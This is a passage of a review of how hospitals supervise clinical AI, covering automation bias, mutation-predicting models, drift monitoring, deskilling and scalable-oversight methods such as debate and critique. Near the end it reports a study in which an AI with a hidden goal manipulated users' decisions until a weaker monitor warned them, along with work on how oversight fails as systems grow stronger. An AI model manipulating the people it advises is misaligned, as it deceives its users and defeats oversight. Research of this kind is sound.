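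When pathologists could see the AI's output from the start, they ordered stains in fewer cases than before its introduction. The share fell from 39% to 24% at one hospital, from 26% to 14% at another and from 40% to 21% at the third. Reports came out 30 hours sooner at one hospital, but the other two had no significant change.

The AI did not flag 17 cases that pathologists reported as cancer or suspicious, including two definite cancers. Yet all eight pathologists who answered the final survey agreed that it did not generally miss suspicious areas, and they ranked its support for a benign diagnosis as its most useful function. Experts tend to search less carefully when they trust an AI's benign results this much. The figures would not include cancers that both the pathologist and the AI missed, because the study used the final report as the reference standard.

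Pathologists also change their grades after seeing the AI's. In *Influence of artificial intelligence assistance on Gleason grading*, specialists at two Dutch hospitals did so in 30 of 182 samples with cancer in the first half of 2025. The reference standard was their own unaided reading, so the study can't show whether the changes improved the grades.

Evidence from routine use is limited compared with that from breast screening. The Utrecht trials mainly measured stain use, and Browning and colleagues did not follow patients to see whether they lived longer or avoided unnecessary treatment. *Clinical readiness of artificial intelligence in urology and andrology*, a review from October 2026, concludes that the research on prostate pathology supports testing AI under supervision more strongly than it supports using it everywhere.

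### Estimating tumour cells against the clock

Rosbach, Ganz and colleagues (2024) counted how often participants gave up a correct answer because of the AI, which none of the studies above did. In their online experiment, reported in *Automation Bias in AI-Assisted Medical Decision-Making under Time Pressure in Computational Pathology*, 28 pathologists, trainees and other pathology staff estimated what percentage of the cells in an image were tumour cells. Laboratories need this estimate because a genetic test can miss a mutation if the sample contains too little tumour.

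Participants judged 20 images first alone and then, at least two weeks later, with an AI's estimate on the screen. They had only ten seconds per image for half the images. The AI was a working system that was accurate on about half the images. An answer counted as correct if it fell on the right side of 25%, the minimum for one common genetic test.

In 38 of the 560 judgments made with AI (7%), a participant who had been right alone followed the AI to a wrong answer. In 29, the AI led a participant to correct a mistake. By this measure, the AI did slightly more harm than good, even though it brought the estimates closer to the truth on average. The 7% is a share of all judgments, including those where the AI was right, so the share must have been higher among those where it was wrong. But some of the 38 might have changed anyway, because people vary when they repeat an estimate, and nobody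 judged the images twice without AI.

Time pressure did not make these reversals more common, as there were 19 with the countdown and 19 without it. But the reversals made under the countdown were further from the truth, with an average error of 28 percentage points compared with 19 without it. A countdown also differs from the pressure of a working day, which comes from the number of specimens waiting.

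A later analysis, *Stuck on Suggestions* (Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues, 2026), found that the AI's estimate influenced the final answer almost as much as the participant's own first estimate. More experienced participants relied on the AI less. Those who felt more confident while using the AI relied on it more, so the higher confidence pathologists reported in CONFIDENT-P is not good evidence that their diagnoses were better.

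### Gene changes that nobody can see on the slide

*Artificial Intelligence for Molecular Biomarker Identification in Gastrointestinal and Hepatobiliary Cancers* reviews 110 studies of AI that infers a tumour's genetic changes and other molecular features from an ordinary slide, in cancers of the digestive system alone.

EAGLE estimates whether a lung cancer has a mutation in the gene EGFR, which determines whether the patient's first treatment should be a drug that targets it. Campanella, Kumar and colleagues (2025), in *Real-world deployment of a fine-tuned pathology foundation model*, trained it on 5,174 slides labelled with the results of genetic sequencing. Sequencing takes two to three weeks, so their New York hospital also runs a rapid test. That test misses about 8% of the mutations and uses up tissue that sequencing may need.

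The researchers ran EAGLE on 197 new samples without using the results in patients' care. They counted samples with very low scores as negative and those with very high scores as positive, so only the rest would have needed the rapid test. This approach would have avoided up to 43% of the rapid tests, and 96% of negative results and 98% of positive results were correct. Patients with a positive result would still need sequencing before treatment, because different mutations call for different drugs.

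A pathologist supervising EAGLE can check whether a slide is suitable for the system. EAGLE maps the areas that most influenced its score, and she can see whether they contain tumour, though not whether they indicate a mutation. One sample that had a mutation but received a low score was mostly blood. On a public collection of slides, EAGLE's AUC rose from 0.86 to 0.92 when the researchers excluded the slides with the worst defects.

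Other problems are harder to spot. *Artificial Intelligence-Based Prediction of Molecular Alterations in Colorectal Cancer* lists differences in staining, scanners, tissue preparation and slice thickness that can make a system less accurate at a new hospital. *Development and retrospective validation of an artificial intelligence system for diagnostic assessment* warns that a model may even learn to recognise the scanner instead of the disease if one hospital's scanner handled more of the severe cases. Checking that an image is clear and complete would not reveal this.

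#### Patients for whom the system works less well

The supervisor also has to know which patients the system was tested on. *Ancestry-Associated Performance Variability of Open-Source AI Models for EGFR Prediction* (Rakaee, Nassar and colleagues, 2026) reports EAGLE's results on 1,759 patients at a Boston cancer centre. Its AUC was 0.83 overall but only 0.68 among patients of Asian ancestry and 0.66 on samples from the lining around the lungs. A rival model trained on Chinese patients did even worse among the Asian patients in Boston (0.52), so a hospital cannot assume that a system will work because its training data came from a similar population.

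With a version of the two-threshold procedure, 95% of negative results in Boston were correct, but the procedure missed 16% of the mutations. The 95% is high partly because only a quarter of the Boston patients had a mutation, whereas 63% of the Asian patients did. If the procedure missed the same share of mutations among the Asian patients, more than one in five of their negative results would be wrong. The true share is probably higher, because the AUC was lower for them.

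### When to order a confirmatory test

Hospitals can use the same arithmetic to decide whom to test. About 15% of patients with bowel cancer have microsatellite instability (MSI), an accumulation of unrepaired DNA errors, according to *Translational AI in whole-slide image cancer histopathology*. Doctors use MSI to help choose patients for immunotherapy, and it can also be a sign of inherited cancer risk. Guidelines recommend testing everyone with bowel cancer, but software could pick out the patients most likely to have MSI.

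*Validation of MSIntuit as an AI-based pre-screening tool for MSI detection* reports a sensitivity of 96% to 98% and a specificity of 46% to 47% for one such product. A newer system had a sensitivity of 95% and a specificity of 91%, according to *Deepath-MSI*. The chance that a patient has MSI even though the software has cleared her is:

(1 − sensitivity) × prevalence ÷ [(1 − sensitivity) × prevalence + specificity × (1 − prevalence)]

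At a sensitivity of 96% and a specificity of 47%, 1.5% of the patients MSIntuit classes as negative would have MSI (0.006 ÷ 0.4055). The table gives approximate results for 1,000 patients, 150 of whom have MSI.

| | MSIntuit | Deepath-MSI |
|---|---|---|
| Patients flagged | 594 | 219 |
| Chance of MSI if flagged | 24% | 65% |
| Patients cleared | 406 | 781 |
| Patients with MSI among those cleared | 6 | 7 or 8 |
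| Chance of MSI if cleared | 1.5% | 1.0% |
| Tests needed to find one of them | 68 | 104 |

Every flagged patient needs a confirmatory test, because even with the newer system, doctors who treated patients based on a flag alone would give about one in three of them a drug for a condition she does not have.

Whether to test the cleared patients depends on how much a hospital values finding one more case. If it would pay for 50 tests to find one patient with MSI, it should test anyone whose chance of having it is above 1 in 50, or 2%, and it can skip the patients whom either system clears. If it would pay for 100 tests, it should also test everyone whom MSIntuit clears, so the software would save no tests. The decision also depends on how common MSI is. In a group where 30% of patients had MSI, 3.5% of those cleared by MSIntuit would have it, and testing them would be worthwhile even for a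 hospital willing to pay for only 50 tests per case found.

These calculations assume that the confirmatory test is always right, but laboratories use several tests for MSI, and these sometimes give conflicting results.

### A forecast that takes ten years to check

No stain or genetic test can confirm a prognosis. The FDA (2025) authorised ArteraAI Prostate, which uses biopsy slides to estimate the risk that a man's prostate cancer will spread to distant organs or kill him within ten years. Its developers trained it on the outcomes of men in earlier clinical trials.

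According to the FDA's decision summary, the pathologist diagnoses the prostate cancer, chooses the slide with the highest grade, and makes sure that the image is sharp and shows all the tissue. After the software produces its report, she confirms that the slide contains cancer, then approves and releases the report. She can stop a forecast based on a bad slide but cannot otherwise tell whether the forecast is right.

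The authorisation covers men aged 55 or over whose cancer has not spread and who are candidates for curative treatment or active surveillance. In the supporting study of 886 men, the cancer spread within ten years in an estimated 3.3% of those rated low-risk and 28.1% of those rated high-risk. Among African American men rated low-risk, the estimate was 9.0%, compared with 2.9% for other men rated low-risk. The study included only 72 African American men, so the size of that gap is very uncertain, but a doctor should know about it before advising an African American patient to delay treatment because of a low score.

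Nobody yet knows how the forecasts change treatment in ordinary practice. A registry set up to measure this had just enrolled its first patient in August 2026 (Clarke 2026, *Registry launches to assess real-world clinical utility of ArteraAI Prostate Test*).

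## How can hospitals supervise a system whose single answers they cannot check?

A hospital can measure how often an AI system's outputs are wrong, and whether that rate is changing, even when nobody can judge each output individually. A pathologist who releases a ten-year forecast for a man with prostate cancer can't tell whether it is right, but her hospital can record every forecast and later check it against whether the cancer spread. The same goes for an AI flag on a mammogram that looks normal, or a mutation score for a slide on which nobody can see a mutation.

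Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026), in *Keeping an Eye on AI*, call this systemic oversight and contrast it with real-time oversight, such as a radiologist correcting the AI's report on one patient. Systemic oversight usually comes too late for the patient whose result was wrong, but it can lead a hospital to move the operating point, stop using the system for some patients, have it retrained or withdraw it. Gaube and colleagues also warn that badly designed oversight can make people responsible for preventing harm without giving them the means to do so. A radiologist who has to approve flags she cannot assess is in that position.

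Most radiology AI in use lacks robust monitoring, according to Stanford HAI's *Operationalizing Real-Time Monitoring of Clinical AI* (2026). Hospitals that do monitor it mostly have experts label a small sample of past cases by hand. Hospitals could combine several methods, each of which misses something.

| Method | How soon it can reveal a problem | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Following patients' outcomes | Weeks to years | Recent changes |
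| Random audit by experts who don't see the AI's output | Weeks | Errors that experts cannot see either |
| Tracking how often the AI flags a case | Days to weeks | A loss of accuracy that barely changes the number of flags |
| Alarms for changed inputs | At once | Changes that nobody thought to track |
| Re-running stored cases with known answers | Soon after a software update | Problems with new equipment or patients |
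| Other models that check each output | At once | Errors that the models share |

### A live test that did not affect care

After testing Google's mammography system on stored images, Kelly and colleagues connected it to two London screening services for about two months from late November 2023. The system processed new mammograms from 12 sites, typically within 18 minutes of the screening, but its output did not affect anyone's care. They analyzed 9,266 cases.

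The researchers had chosen the AI's recall threshold using images from around 2016. They wanted its recall rate to be at most two percentage points higher than the first reader's, and the number of arbitrations to be less than 2.5 times the usual number. After about two weeks they checked the recall rates, found them far too high, and raised the threshold.

| | First reader, initial period | AI, initial threshold | First reader, later period | AI, new threshold |
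|---|---|---|---|---|
| Service 1 | 3.8% | 11.3% | 4.7% | 6.7% |
| Service 2 | 5.3% | 12.3% | 4.7% | 10.0% |

In the initial period, the AI would have recalled about 440 of 3,678 women, while the first readers recalled about 175. If the system had been in use, many of the extra flags would have gone to arbitration panels. The new threshold brought service 1 just within the limit, but only because its first readers had also begun to recall more women. Service 2 remained well above the limit.

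The AI could still tell cancer from healthy tissue as well as before. Its AUC was 0.98 on both the old and the new images when the researchers used the same short follow-up for both. But its scores had shifted, so the old threshold flagged more women. A hospital can correct this kind of drift by moving the threshold. If the AI had become worse at ranking women by risk, no threshold would have restored its accuracy, and it might have needed retraining. Kelly and colleagues suspect that newer mammography machines, a different mix of patients and a change in the readers' habits all contributed to the mismatch.

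They relied on recall rates because the women's outcomes were not yet known. But recall rates barely change when the AI misses more cancers. If 6 in every 1,000 women have cancer and the AI's sensitivity falls from 90% to 80%, its recall rate drops by only 0.06 percentage points. The rates in London varied far more than that from week to week. Two months of data was also too little to show whether the system worked equally well for different groups of women.

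Even so, running the system silently for two weeks was enough to reveal a serious problem before it affected any patients. A hospital could repeat the test whenever it installs new mammography machines or a new version of the software.

### How long missed cancers take to show

If 6 in every 1,000 women screened have cancer, 10,000 screens will include 60 women with cancer. An AI with 90% sensitivity misses about 6 of them and one with 80% sensitivity misses about 12, but counts this small vary a good deal by chance. If a hospital investigates whenever it counts 11 or more misses in a period of 10,000 screens, it will raise a false alarm in about 4% of periods when sensitivity is still 90%, and it will overlook a fall to 80% about a third of the time. With 40,000 screens, the expected counts are 24 and 48, and chance variation would rarely make one look like the other.

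The two London services screened more than 10,000 women in two months, so a large programme can reach these numbers quickly. It takes much longer to learn which women had cancer. If a radiologist also reads each mammogram and finds a cancer that the AI missed, the hospital knows within weeks. If the AI misses a cancer when reading alone, or the radiologist misses it too, the cancer may be found only between screens, as an interval cancer, or at the next screen, up to three years later in Britain. By then the hospital may have replaced the software. Trials such as MASAI provide outcomes for the version they tested, but not for another hospital's machines and patients.

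Hospitals can spot a system's errors much sooner where disease is common and doctors soon learn the correct diagnosis. Fang, Johnston and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Real-time Assessment of Intracranial Hemorrhage Detection AI*, report that 16.7% of 8,935 head scans at their Stanford hospital between July and November 2024 showed bleeding in the brain. At that rate, a hospital would find 60 such cases in about 360 scans, which Stanford performs in roughly a week.

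### What an audit can establish

In a random audit, experts re-read a random sample of cases without seeing the AI's output. The sample has to be random because auditors who review only disagreements will never find a mistake that the AI and the first expert both made. The AI's answer has to be hidden from the auditors because seeing it would draw them towards it.

If the true error rate is *p*, the chance of finding no errors in *n* cases is (1 − *p*)ⁿ, or roughly e^(−*pn*). This falls to 5% when *pn* is about 3. So if auditors find no errors in *n* cases, the hospital can be 95% confident that the error rate is below about 3/*n*.

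This is a weak guarantee for rare diseases. Suppose auditors re-read 300 mammograms that the AI cleared and find no missed cancers. The AI could still be missing up to 10 cancers per 1,000 women, which is more than the 6 per 1,000 who have cancer at all, so the audit establishes nothing about its sensitivity. To show that the AI misses fewer than 0.6 per 1,000 (90% sensitivity), auditors would have to re-read 5,000 mammograms and find no missed cancers. An AI with 95% sensitivity would usually fail that test, because the sample would contain one or two missed cancers on average.

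Starting from known cancers takes far less work. The hospital could list the next 60 women diagnosed with breast cancer, however doctors found it, and look up what the AI had reported on their last mammograms. If it had flagged all 60, its miss rate would probably be below 5%. In practice it will have missed some, and the hospital can compare that number with those from earlier years. This method doesn't measure false alarms, but those are common enough for a small random audit to measure.

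Auditors who examine the same images as an AI system can find only the mistakes that are visible to them. To audit a system such as EAGLE, which infers lung cancer mutations from a slide, a hospital would have to sequence a random sample of the tumours that the system called negative. About 4% of EAGLE's negative results were wrong in New York. At that rate, sequencing 300 of these tumours would reveal about 12 missed mutations, and the hospital could fairly easily notice if that number doubled.

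### Alarms and planted test cases

A hospital can also watch what goes into the system. Image files usually record the model of the machine that took them, so software can raise an alarm when a new model appears. In the older NHS images, the AI recalled women far more often when a newer model of machine had taken the mammogram, and an alarm would have prompted someone to check the threshold for that machine. The hospital could also track patients' ages, the share of images the AI rejects and the spread of its scores. But a change in any of these doesn't necessarily mean the AI has become less accurate, and staff who receive many alarms about harmless changes will start to ignore them, as Penda's clinicians did.

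Before using a software update on patients, the hospital can run the new version on stored cases with known outcomes and compare the results with those of the old version. This takes little time and can reveal a fault. However, stored cases cannot show how the software will handle images from a machine the hospital bought later.

Planted test cases can show whether the human supervisor notices the AI's mistakes. At airports, software inserts images of weapons into X-rays of real luggage, then tells the screener whether she caught them. A hospital could slip an old mammogram with a wrong AI output into a radiologist's worklist and remove it before it reached anyone's medical record. At the rate in the NHS study, a radiologist who reads 6,000 mammograms a year would see about four cancers that the AI had missed but the human programme would diagnose. One planted case a week would add 52 a year,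 and she would learn immediately whether she had been right.

The method's success in luggage screening doesn't guarantee that it would work in radiology. If a hospital planted too many cancers, its radiologists might become too ready to recall real patients. The radiologists in Al-Bazzaz's study seem to have become too ready to recall when they read a test set with a high proportion of cancers.

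### Five models that check a sixth

Fang and colleagues built the ensembled monitoring model to monitor commercial software that detects bleeding in the brain. Five other models, trained on up to 18,370 public scans, each decide whether a new scan shows a haemorrhage. The more of them agree with the commercial software, the more confidence the radiologist can have in its answer. The monitor doesn't need access to the software's internal workings, which manufacturers rarely disclose.

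The researchers tested the monitor on 2,919 scans, using a product that the FDA had cleared.

| | Product right | Product wrong | Share wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| All five models agreed with the product | 1,479 | 138 | 9% |
| At least one model disagreed | 848 | 454 | 35% |

A disagreement was therefore a useful warning. Fang and colleagues stress that the monitor and the product failed together on only 4% of scans. But all five models agreed with the product on 138 of the 592 scans it got wrong, nearly a quarter. The published counts also imply that the product missed 532 of the 1,315 haemorrhages, and that none of the five models detected 117 of those. A radiologist who relaxed when the product and all five models agreed would be most at risk of missing these bleeds, which were mostly very small or faint.

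The value of a low-confidence warning depends on how common the disease is and whether the product reported a positive or negative result. Fang and colleagues calculated the effect of having a radiologist review every low-confidence result, assuming the radiologist was always right. They counted a review as a false alarm if the product had been right, and their false-alarm rates appear to be shares of all scans, not of reviews. If 5% of patients had a haemorrhage, reviewing low-confidence positive results would improve accuracy on positive results by 38%, with a false-alarm rate of 0.14%. Reviewing low-confidence negative results would improve accuracy by only 0.41%, with a false-alarm rate of 1.4%. If 30% of patients had a haemorrhage, reviewing low-confidence negative results would be worthwhile, with a gain of 3.4% and a false-alarm rate of 1.1%.

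Fang and colleagues suggest that hospitals could also track agreement over weeks or months, since a sudden change might indicate drift. They did not test this, and it would work only if the cause of the drift affected the monitor and the product differently. If a new scanner caused all six models to make the same errors, they would still agree.

### Do experts keep the skills that supervision requires?

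Audits and second readings depend on people who can do the task without AI. If those people lose that skill by relying on AI, which researchers call deskilling, they will find fewer of the AI's mistakes, and the AI will seem to be improving.

The best-known evidence comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor inspects the bowel with a camera and removes adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) covers four Polish centres that introduced AI in late 2021 as part of a randomised trial. The AI marked possible growths on the screen. It switched on automatically on some days and off on others, so the same doctors worked both with and without it.

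The researchers compared colonoscopies done without AI in the three months before the AI was introduced with colonoscopies done without it in the three months after. They left out the first 100 procedures at each centre after the introduction, while doctors were getting used to the AI. Each of the 19 doctors had performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies.

| | Colonoscopies | Patients with at least one adenoma or cancer found |
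|---|---|---|
| Before AI | 795 | 28.4% |
| After AI arrived, AI off | 648 | 22.4% |
| After AI arrived, AI on | 734 | 25.3% |

Detection without AI fell by 6.0 percentage points (confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5) and remained lower after adjustment for patients' age and sex. Budzyń and colleagues suggest that doctors who get used to AI may become less motivated and attentive without it. They cite an experiment in which doctors' eyes travelled less across the screen when AI was on.

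#### Other explanations for the Polish results

The mix of patients may have changed. Poland suspended its colonoscopy screening programme on 1 January 2022, a few weeks after the centres introduced the AI. This let the centres take more patients from their waiting lists, and the number of diagnostic colonoscopies rose from 795 to 1,382. The reason for the examination was unknown for more than a third of the patients, so the researchers could not fully adjust for differences between the groups.

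The doctors may also have hurried their inspections. Zhou (2025) points out in *Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy* that the study did not report how long they spent inspecting the bowel, which can strongly affect how many adenomas they find.

Chance may have exaggerated the fall too. The two centres with the highest detection rates before AI had the largest falls, from 39.7% to 27.6% and from 29.4% to 21.0%. The other two fell from 22.9% to 19.0% and from 21.7% to 20.9%. Unusually high rates tend to fall back towards the average, as Budzyń and colleagues acknowledge.

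The results with AI on also cast some doubt on deskilling as the whole explanation. The same AI had raised detection by about 20% in an earlier randomised trial. In Poland, detection with the AI was lower than before it was introduced, though this difference could be due to chance. A change in patients or workload would lower detection with and without AI. Deskilling could lower both only if doctors had also begun to search less carefully when the AI was on.

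If the deskilling was real, it could also bias trials in which the same experts alternate between working with and without AI, as the Utrecht pathologists did in CONFIDENT-B. A loss of unaided skill would make the AI look more helpful than it is.

#### Later studies of colonoscopy

In *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026) followed 13 Norwegian doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies. Each doctor worked first without AI, then with it, then without it again. The researchers counted the patients in whom the doctor found a polyp of at least 5 mm.

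| | Before AI | With AI | After AI removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six experienced doctors | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |
| Seven less experienced doctors | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |

After adjustment for differences between patients, neither group performed significantly better or worse without AI at the end than at the start. For the experienced doctors, though, the confidence interval includes a fall from 28.3% to about 23%. AI had not helped them while it was on, so they may not have relied on it enough to lose any skill.

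The Norwegian and Polish results could both be right, because the Polish doctors were still using AI on other days, while the Norwegians had stopped. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that deskilling may disappear once the AI is gone. If so, doctors would not lose their skills permanently, but they could still perform worse when a hospital's AI breaks down for a day.

*Author commentary on Taishi Okumura et al* (2026) summarises a three-year study of 53 doctors in Japan who did some colonoscopies with AI and some without. Doctors who started with high detection rates kept improving without AI, and the others did not change significantly. But doctors may improve over three years for many reasons, as Pedersen and colleagues note, and ordinary learning could have hidden some deskilling.

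### Trainees and practice without AI

Trainees who always work with AI may never acquire the skills that experienced doctors can lose. The Norwegian trial does not show how likely this is. Its seven less experienced doctors had each done at least 100 colonoscopies before it began, and three of them did 25 or fewer in the last phase. Their adjusted detection rate without AI did not improve between the first and last phases, which were about 17 months apart on average. The trial had no comparison group of trainees who had never used AI, so it is unclear whether AI held these doctors back.

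The trial does show that results with AI are a poor measure of a trainee's own ability. An examiner who saw only the colonoscopies done with AI would have credited these doctors with a detection rate of 39.5%, but without it they found polyps in 31.9% of patients. In a letter with the same title as the Polish study it discusses, van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025) recommend that hospitals audit performance with and without AI separately. They do not think it is harmful in itself for doctors to practise a task less once AI does it reliably, as long as the doctors can still recognise when the AI is misleading them.

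They also recommend scheduled periods of work or simulation with the AI off. In another letter published with theirs, Levartovsky and Kopylov recommend the same for trainees, along with formal tests of competence. They fear that trainees will learn to look for the AI's marks instead of searching for polyps, and so miss any that it doesn't mark.

There is little evidence that time without AI is enough to preserve skill. After they began using AI, the Polish doctors still did 47% of their colonoscopies without it. If their skill did decline, this much unaided work did not prevent it. The Japanese doctors also worked both with and without AI, and their unaided detection did not fall. Yuichi Mori, who worked on both the Polish and the Norwegian studies, told Scientific American that there is no established solution to deskilling.

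Feedback may matter more than the amount of unaided work. A doctor who misses a polyp without AI usually doesn't find out, so she gets little chance to correct her technique. Unaided practice on real patients can also harm them. At the Norwegian rates, about eight more patients in every hundred would go home with an undetected polyp if a less experienced doctor worked without AI. Radiologists and pathologists can avoid this risk by practising on stored cases with known answers. Doctors who perform colonoscopies can practise recognising polyps on video, but not moving the camera to find them.

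Stored cases would also make it easier to see whose skill is declining. To reliably detect a fall in one doctor's adenoma detection rate from 28% to 22%, a hospital would need about 800 unaided colonoscopies from before AI was introduced and another 800 from after. The Polish doctors averaged about 42 before and 34 after. A department can pool its doctors' results to look for an average decline, but it would need a test with many known abnormalities to identify the doctors who need more practice.

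## Can scalable oversight methods from AI research help experts?

A hospital can learn from audits how often its AI is wrong, but a physician who has to approve one diagnosis needs help with that diagnosis. AI researchers call this problem scalable oversight, and they study methods meant to let a weaker supervisor reliably judge a stronger system. Developers need such methods because they train language models partly on people's ratings of the models' answers, and a rater who can't tell a good answer from a convincing bad one will sometimes reward the bad one.

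Most scalable oversight methods assume that judging an answer can be easier than producing it. For example, a physician can order a blood test to check for a disease that only the AI had thought of. This assumption fails when judging an answer takes the same skill as producing it, as when a radiologist has to decide whether a faint shadow is a tumour.

According to Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield (2026), in *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research*, Amodei and colleagues defined scalable oversight in 2016 as making good use of limited human supervision during training. The supervisor was short of time but could presumably recognise a right answer. By 2022, Bowman and colleagues were using the term for supervising systems that may be better than people at most of the skills a task requires. Bodkin and colleagues know of no documented case of a leading AI company using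 scalable oversight methods in production, so the evidence comes almost entirely from experiments.

### Four methods applied to one patient

Suppose a 45-year-old woman comes to hospital with chest pain, fever and sore joints. Her physician suspects a viral infection around the heart. An AI that is usually more accurate than the physician proposes lupus instead.

The physician could split the AI's claim into parts that she can check, a method known as decomposition. She could ask whether an ultrasound scan shows fluid around the heart, whether the woman has the antibodies that nearly all lupus patients have, and whether there is protein in her urine. Each question is easier than the diagnosis, and the physician can answer it from the record or with a test. But every part can be true while the conclusion is false, because other diseases cause the same findings. Splitting the claim also makes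 it harder to see how the parts fit together. *Human–LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (Zhang, Foster and Sedoc, 2026) describes experiments from 2020 in which each judge saw only one step of an argument. The judges caught some invalid arguments, but their opinions of single steps varied widely and the combined verdict was unreliable.

In a debate, one model argues for lupus and another for a viral infection, and the physician decides between them. Each model has a reason to expose the other's mistakes. If the first says the joint pain began months ago, the second can point to a clinic note that dates it to last week, and the physician only has to read that note. Debate works if true arguments are easier to defend than false ones. It can fail if a model builds an argument so long or technical that the physician can't find the flaw and the opponent can't explain it to her.

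A simpler method is a written critique, in which a second model lists weaknesses in the AI's reasoning. It might point out that the woman takes hydralazine, a blood pressure drug that can cause an illness resembling lupus. The physician can confirm from her medication list that she takes it. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) cites earlier studies which found that such critiques help people notice flaws in summaries and computer code, but that critics also invent problems. Larger models write better critiques, but their own answers are harder to criticise.

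Finally, the physician could accept the diagnosis only after it passes checks that a false diagnosis would probably fail. For example, after the AI gives its final diagnosis of lupus, she might order an antibody test that is rarely positive in people without the disease. If the AI had already used the test result to reach its diagnosis, that result would not be a fresh check.

### Debates with human and model judges

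Early experiments compared debate with "consultancy", in which a single adviser argues for one answer and responds to the judge's questions. In *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (2023), Michael and colleagues presented what they called the first empirical evidence that debate works as oversight on a realistic task. Judges answered questions about a text that only the debaters or the adviser could read. They were more accurate with a debate than with an adviser whom the researchers had told to defend the wrong answer half the time. Many of the mistakes under consultancy happened because the adviser had obscured the relevant evidence.

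Khan and colleagues (2024) ran similar comparisons with language models as debaters and advisers, and again found that debate helped. The advisers were wrong half the time by design. Judges agreed more often with stronger advisers, so they became less accurate as the advisers improved. Kenton and colleagues (2024) used weaker language models as judges, added mathematics, coding, logic and image tasks, and found smaller gains from debate.

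Elasky and colleagues suggest one reason for the difference. When the judge can't see the text, a debate helps partly by supplying quotations from it, and this helps less when the judge can read everything. A physician usually has the whole record, so the less encouraging experiments are closer to her situation.

In a later experiment, *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025), members of the American public judged whether general statements about COVID-19 were true. They were more accurate after a debate between two AI systems than after talking to a single AI adviser, even if they had held strong views beforehand. The experiment did not test whether debate helps clinicians make judgments about a patient.

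#### What the judge has to do with a critique

Elasky and colleagues had a stronger model solve a programming problem or a logic puzzle and argue for its solution. A critic then agreed or disagreed, and a weaker model, given both the problem and the solution, judged whether the solution was right. For example, Claude Opus 4.5 judged puzzle solutions from Opus 4.6. Opus 4.5 solved 28.8% of the puzzles on its own, and Opus 4.6 solved 60.5%.

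In three of the five pairs of models, adding a critic raised the judge's score by 14 to 16 points under the main set of instructions. The score gives equal weight to recognising right and wrong solutions. The judge improved mostly by rejecting wrong solutions it would otherwise have accepted. The critic's opening statement produced nearly all of the gain, and further rounds of argument made no measurable difference.

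In the other two pairs, the critic was no better than the judge at telling right solutions from wrong ones. Those judges also checked the solution much less often after reading a critique, noting only that the critic disagreed. Elasky and colleagues conclude that critiques help only if the critic is better than the judge at recognising errors and the judge tests what the critic says. With only five pairs, this is a plausible hypothesis, not an established rule, but a hospital could test both conditions on old cases before paying for a critic. In the lupus case, the critique helps a physician who reads about hydralazine and then checks the medication list, but a physician who only counts it as a vote against lupus may do worse than if she had never seen it.

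A critic can be useful even if it is weaker than the system it criticises. In *LLM Wardens* (Wachowiak, Blain and colleagues, 2026), 120 members of the public made decisions, such as which candidate to hire, while talking to an AI that sometimes had a hidden goal. When it had one, the AI achieved it in 65.4% of conversations. That fell to 30.4% when a weaker model watched the conversation and privately warned the user of manipulation. The warnings also made users 8.6 percentage points less likely to reach the appropriate decision when the AI was honest, partly because the weaker model mistook a discussion of the candidates' strengths and weaknesses for manipulation. A diagnostic AI is more likely to be mistaken than manipulative, and mistakes may be harder to detect from a conversation.

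### Supervisors who know that the system is usually right

In many debate experiments the adviser is wrong half the time, so a judge gains nothing by simply agreeing. A physician using AI knows that it is right far more often than that. *Confirmation bias* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2025) studied supervisors in that position. The researchers gave 192 online participants four two-choice questions each, on contract law, the law of evidence, medicine and the grammar of Lojban, an invented language. Participants knew that the model was usually correct, and the researchers chose questions so that its initial answer was right on exactly three of the four.

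Participants answered alone, questioned the model for as long as they liked, and then answered again. Half of them first read the model's arguments for both possible answers, a simple form of debate.

| | Correct answers |
|---|---|
| Participants before talking to the model | 55% |
| Participants afterwards, without both arguments | 69% |
| Participants afterwards, with both arguments | 73% |
| Model alone | 75% |

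Participants who read the two arguments did about as well as the model, while the others did significantly worse than it. The arguments helped on questions the model had got wrong but did not help significantly overall, and they made participants' stated probabilities less accurate. Reading both sides probably raised *a*, the share of the model's errors that people corrected, but also made them doubt some of its correct answers.

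Some participants did find real errors. In 72 conversations, the participant reached the right answer even though the model's first answer was wrong. In 40 of these, the participant drew out contradictions, combined information from several questions, or both. In another 20, the model simply changed to the right answer during the conversation.

In a second experiment, participants researched GPT-4's answers online, some with GPT-4's guidance on how to check them. Both groups became more confident in its answers, including the wrong ones, and the guidance gave no overall advantage.

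Recchia and colleagues also reanalysed the experiment by Bowman's team, in which people talking to a language model had outperformed both the model and people working alone. On factual questions, participants who had more than one exchange with the model were less likely to be right. The participants in general may have succeeded mostly by answering the questions they knew and accepting the model's answers to the rest. This works as long as people know things that the model doesn't, which becomes less common as models improve.

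### How success falls as the gap grows

In *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025) tried to measure how quickly supervision fails as systems improve. They treated it as a game between a supervisor and a stronger system, and rated both players on the Elo scale used in chess. A chess player rated 400 points above an opponent should win about ten of every eleven games, counting a draw as half a win.

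When the supervisor was 400 points below the supervised system in general ability, its estimated success rate was 51.7% in a debate, 13.5% in Mafia (a game about identifying hidden enemies), 10.0% in finding a flaw planted in computer code, and 9.4% in a war game. The games set different tasks, so debate's higher rate doesn't show that it is the best method. All four rates fell further when the supervised system was stronger.

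Engels and colleagues also studied a chain in which a trusted model supervises a slightly stronger one, which then supervises the next. A physician at the start of such a chain would have to rely on every link. Without a chain, the gap in ability between physician and model widens each time the hospital buys a better model, because the physician improves little. A critique or debate method that worked with last year's model therefore needs testing again with this year's.

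### Accepting a claim only after it passes checks

Zhang and colleagues, writing in September 2026, worked out when a person can safely accept a claim she could not have produced herself. They drew on interactive proofs from computer science, in which a weak verifier questions a powerful prover that may be lying. Unlike the classical theory, theirs allows for a verifier who makes mistakes.

Let *f* be the chance that a false claim passes a check when the person carries it out correctly, and let *c* be the chance that she does carry it out correctly. A false claim then passes with a probability of at most:

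1 − *c*(1 − *f*)

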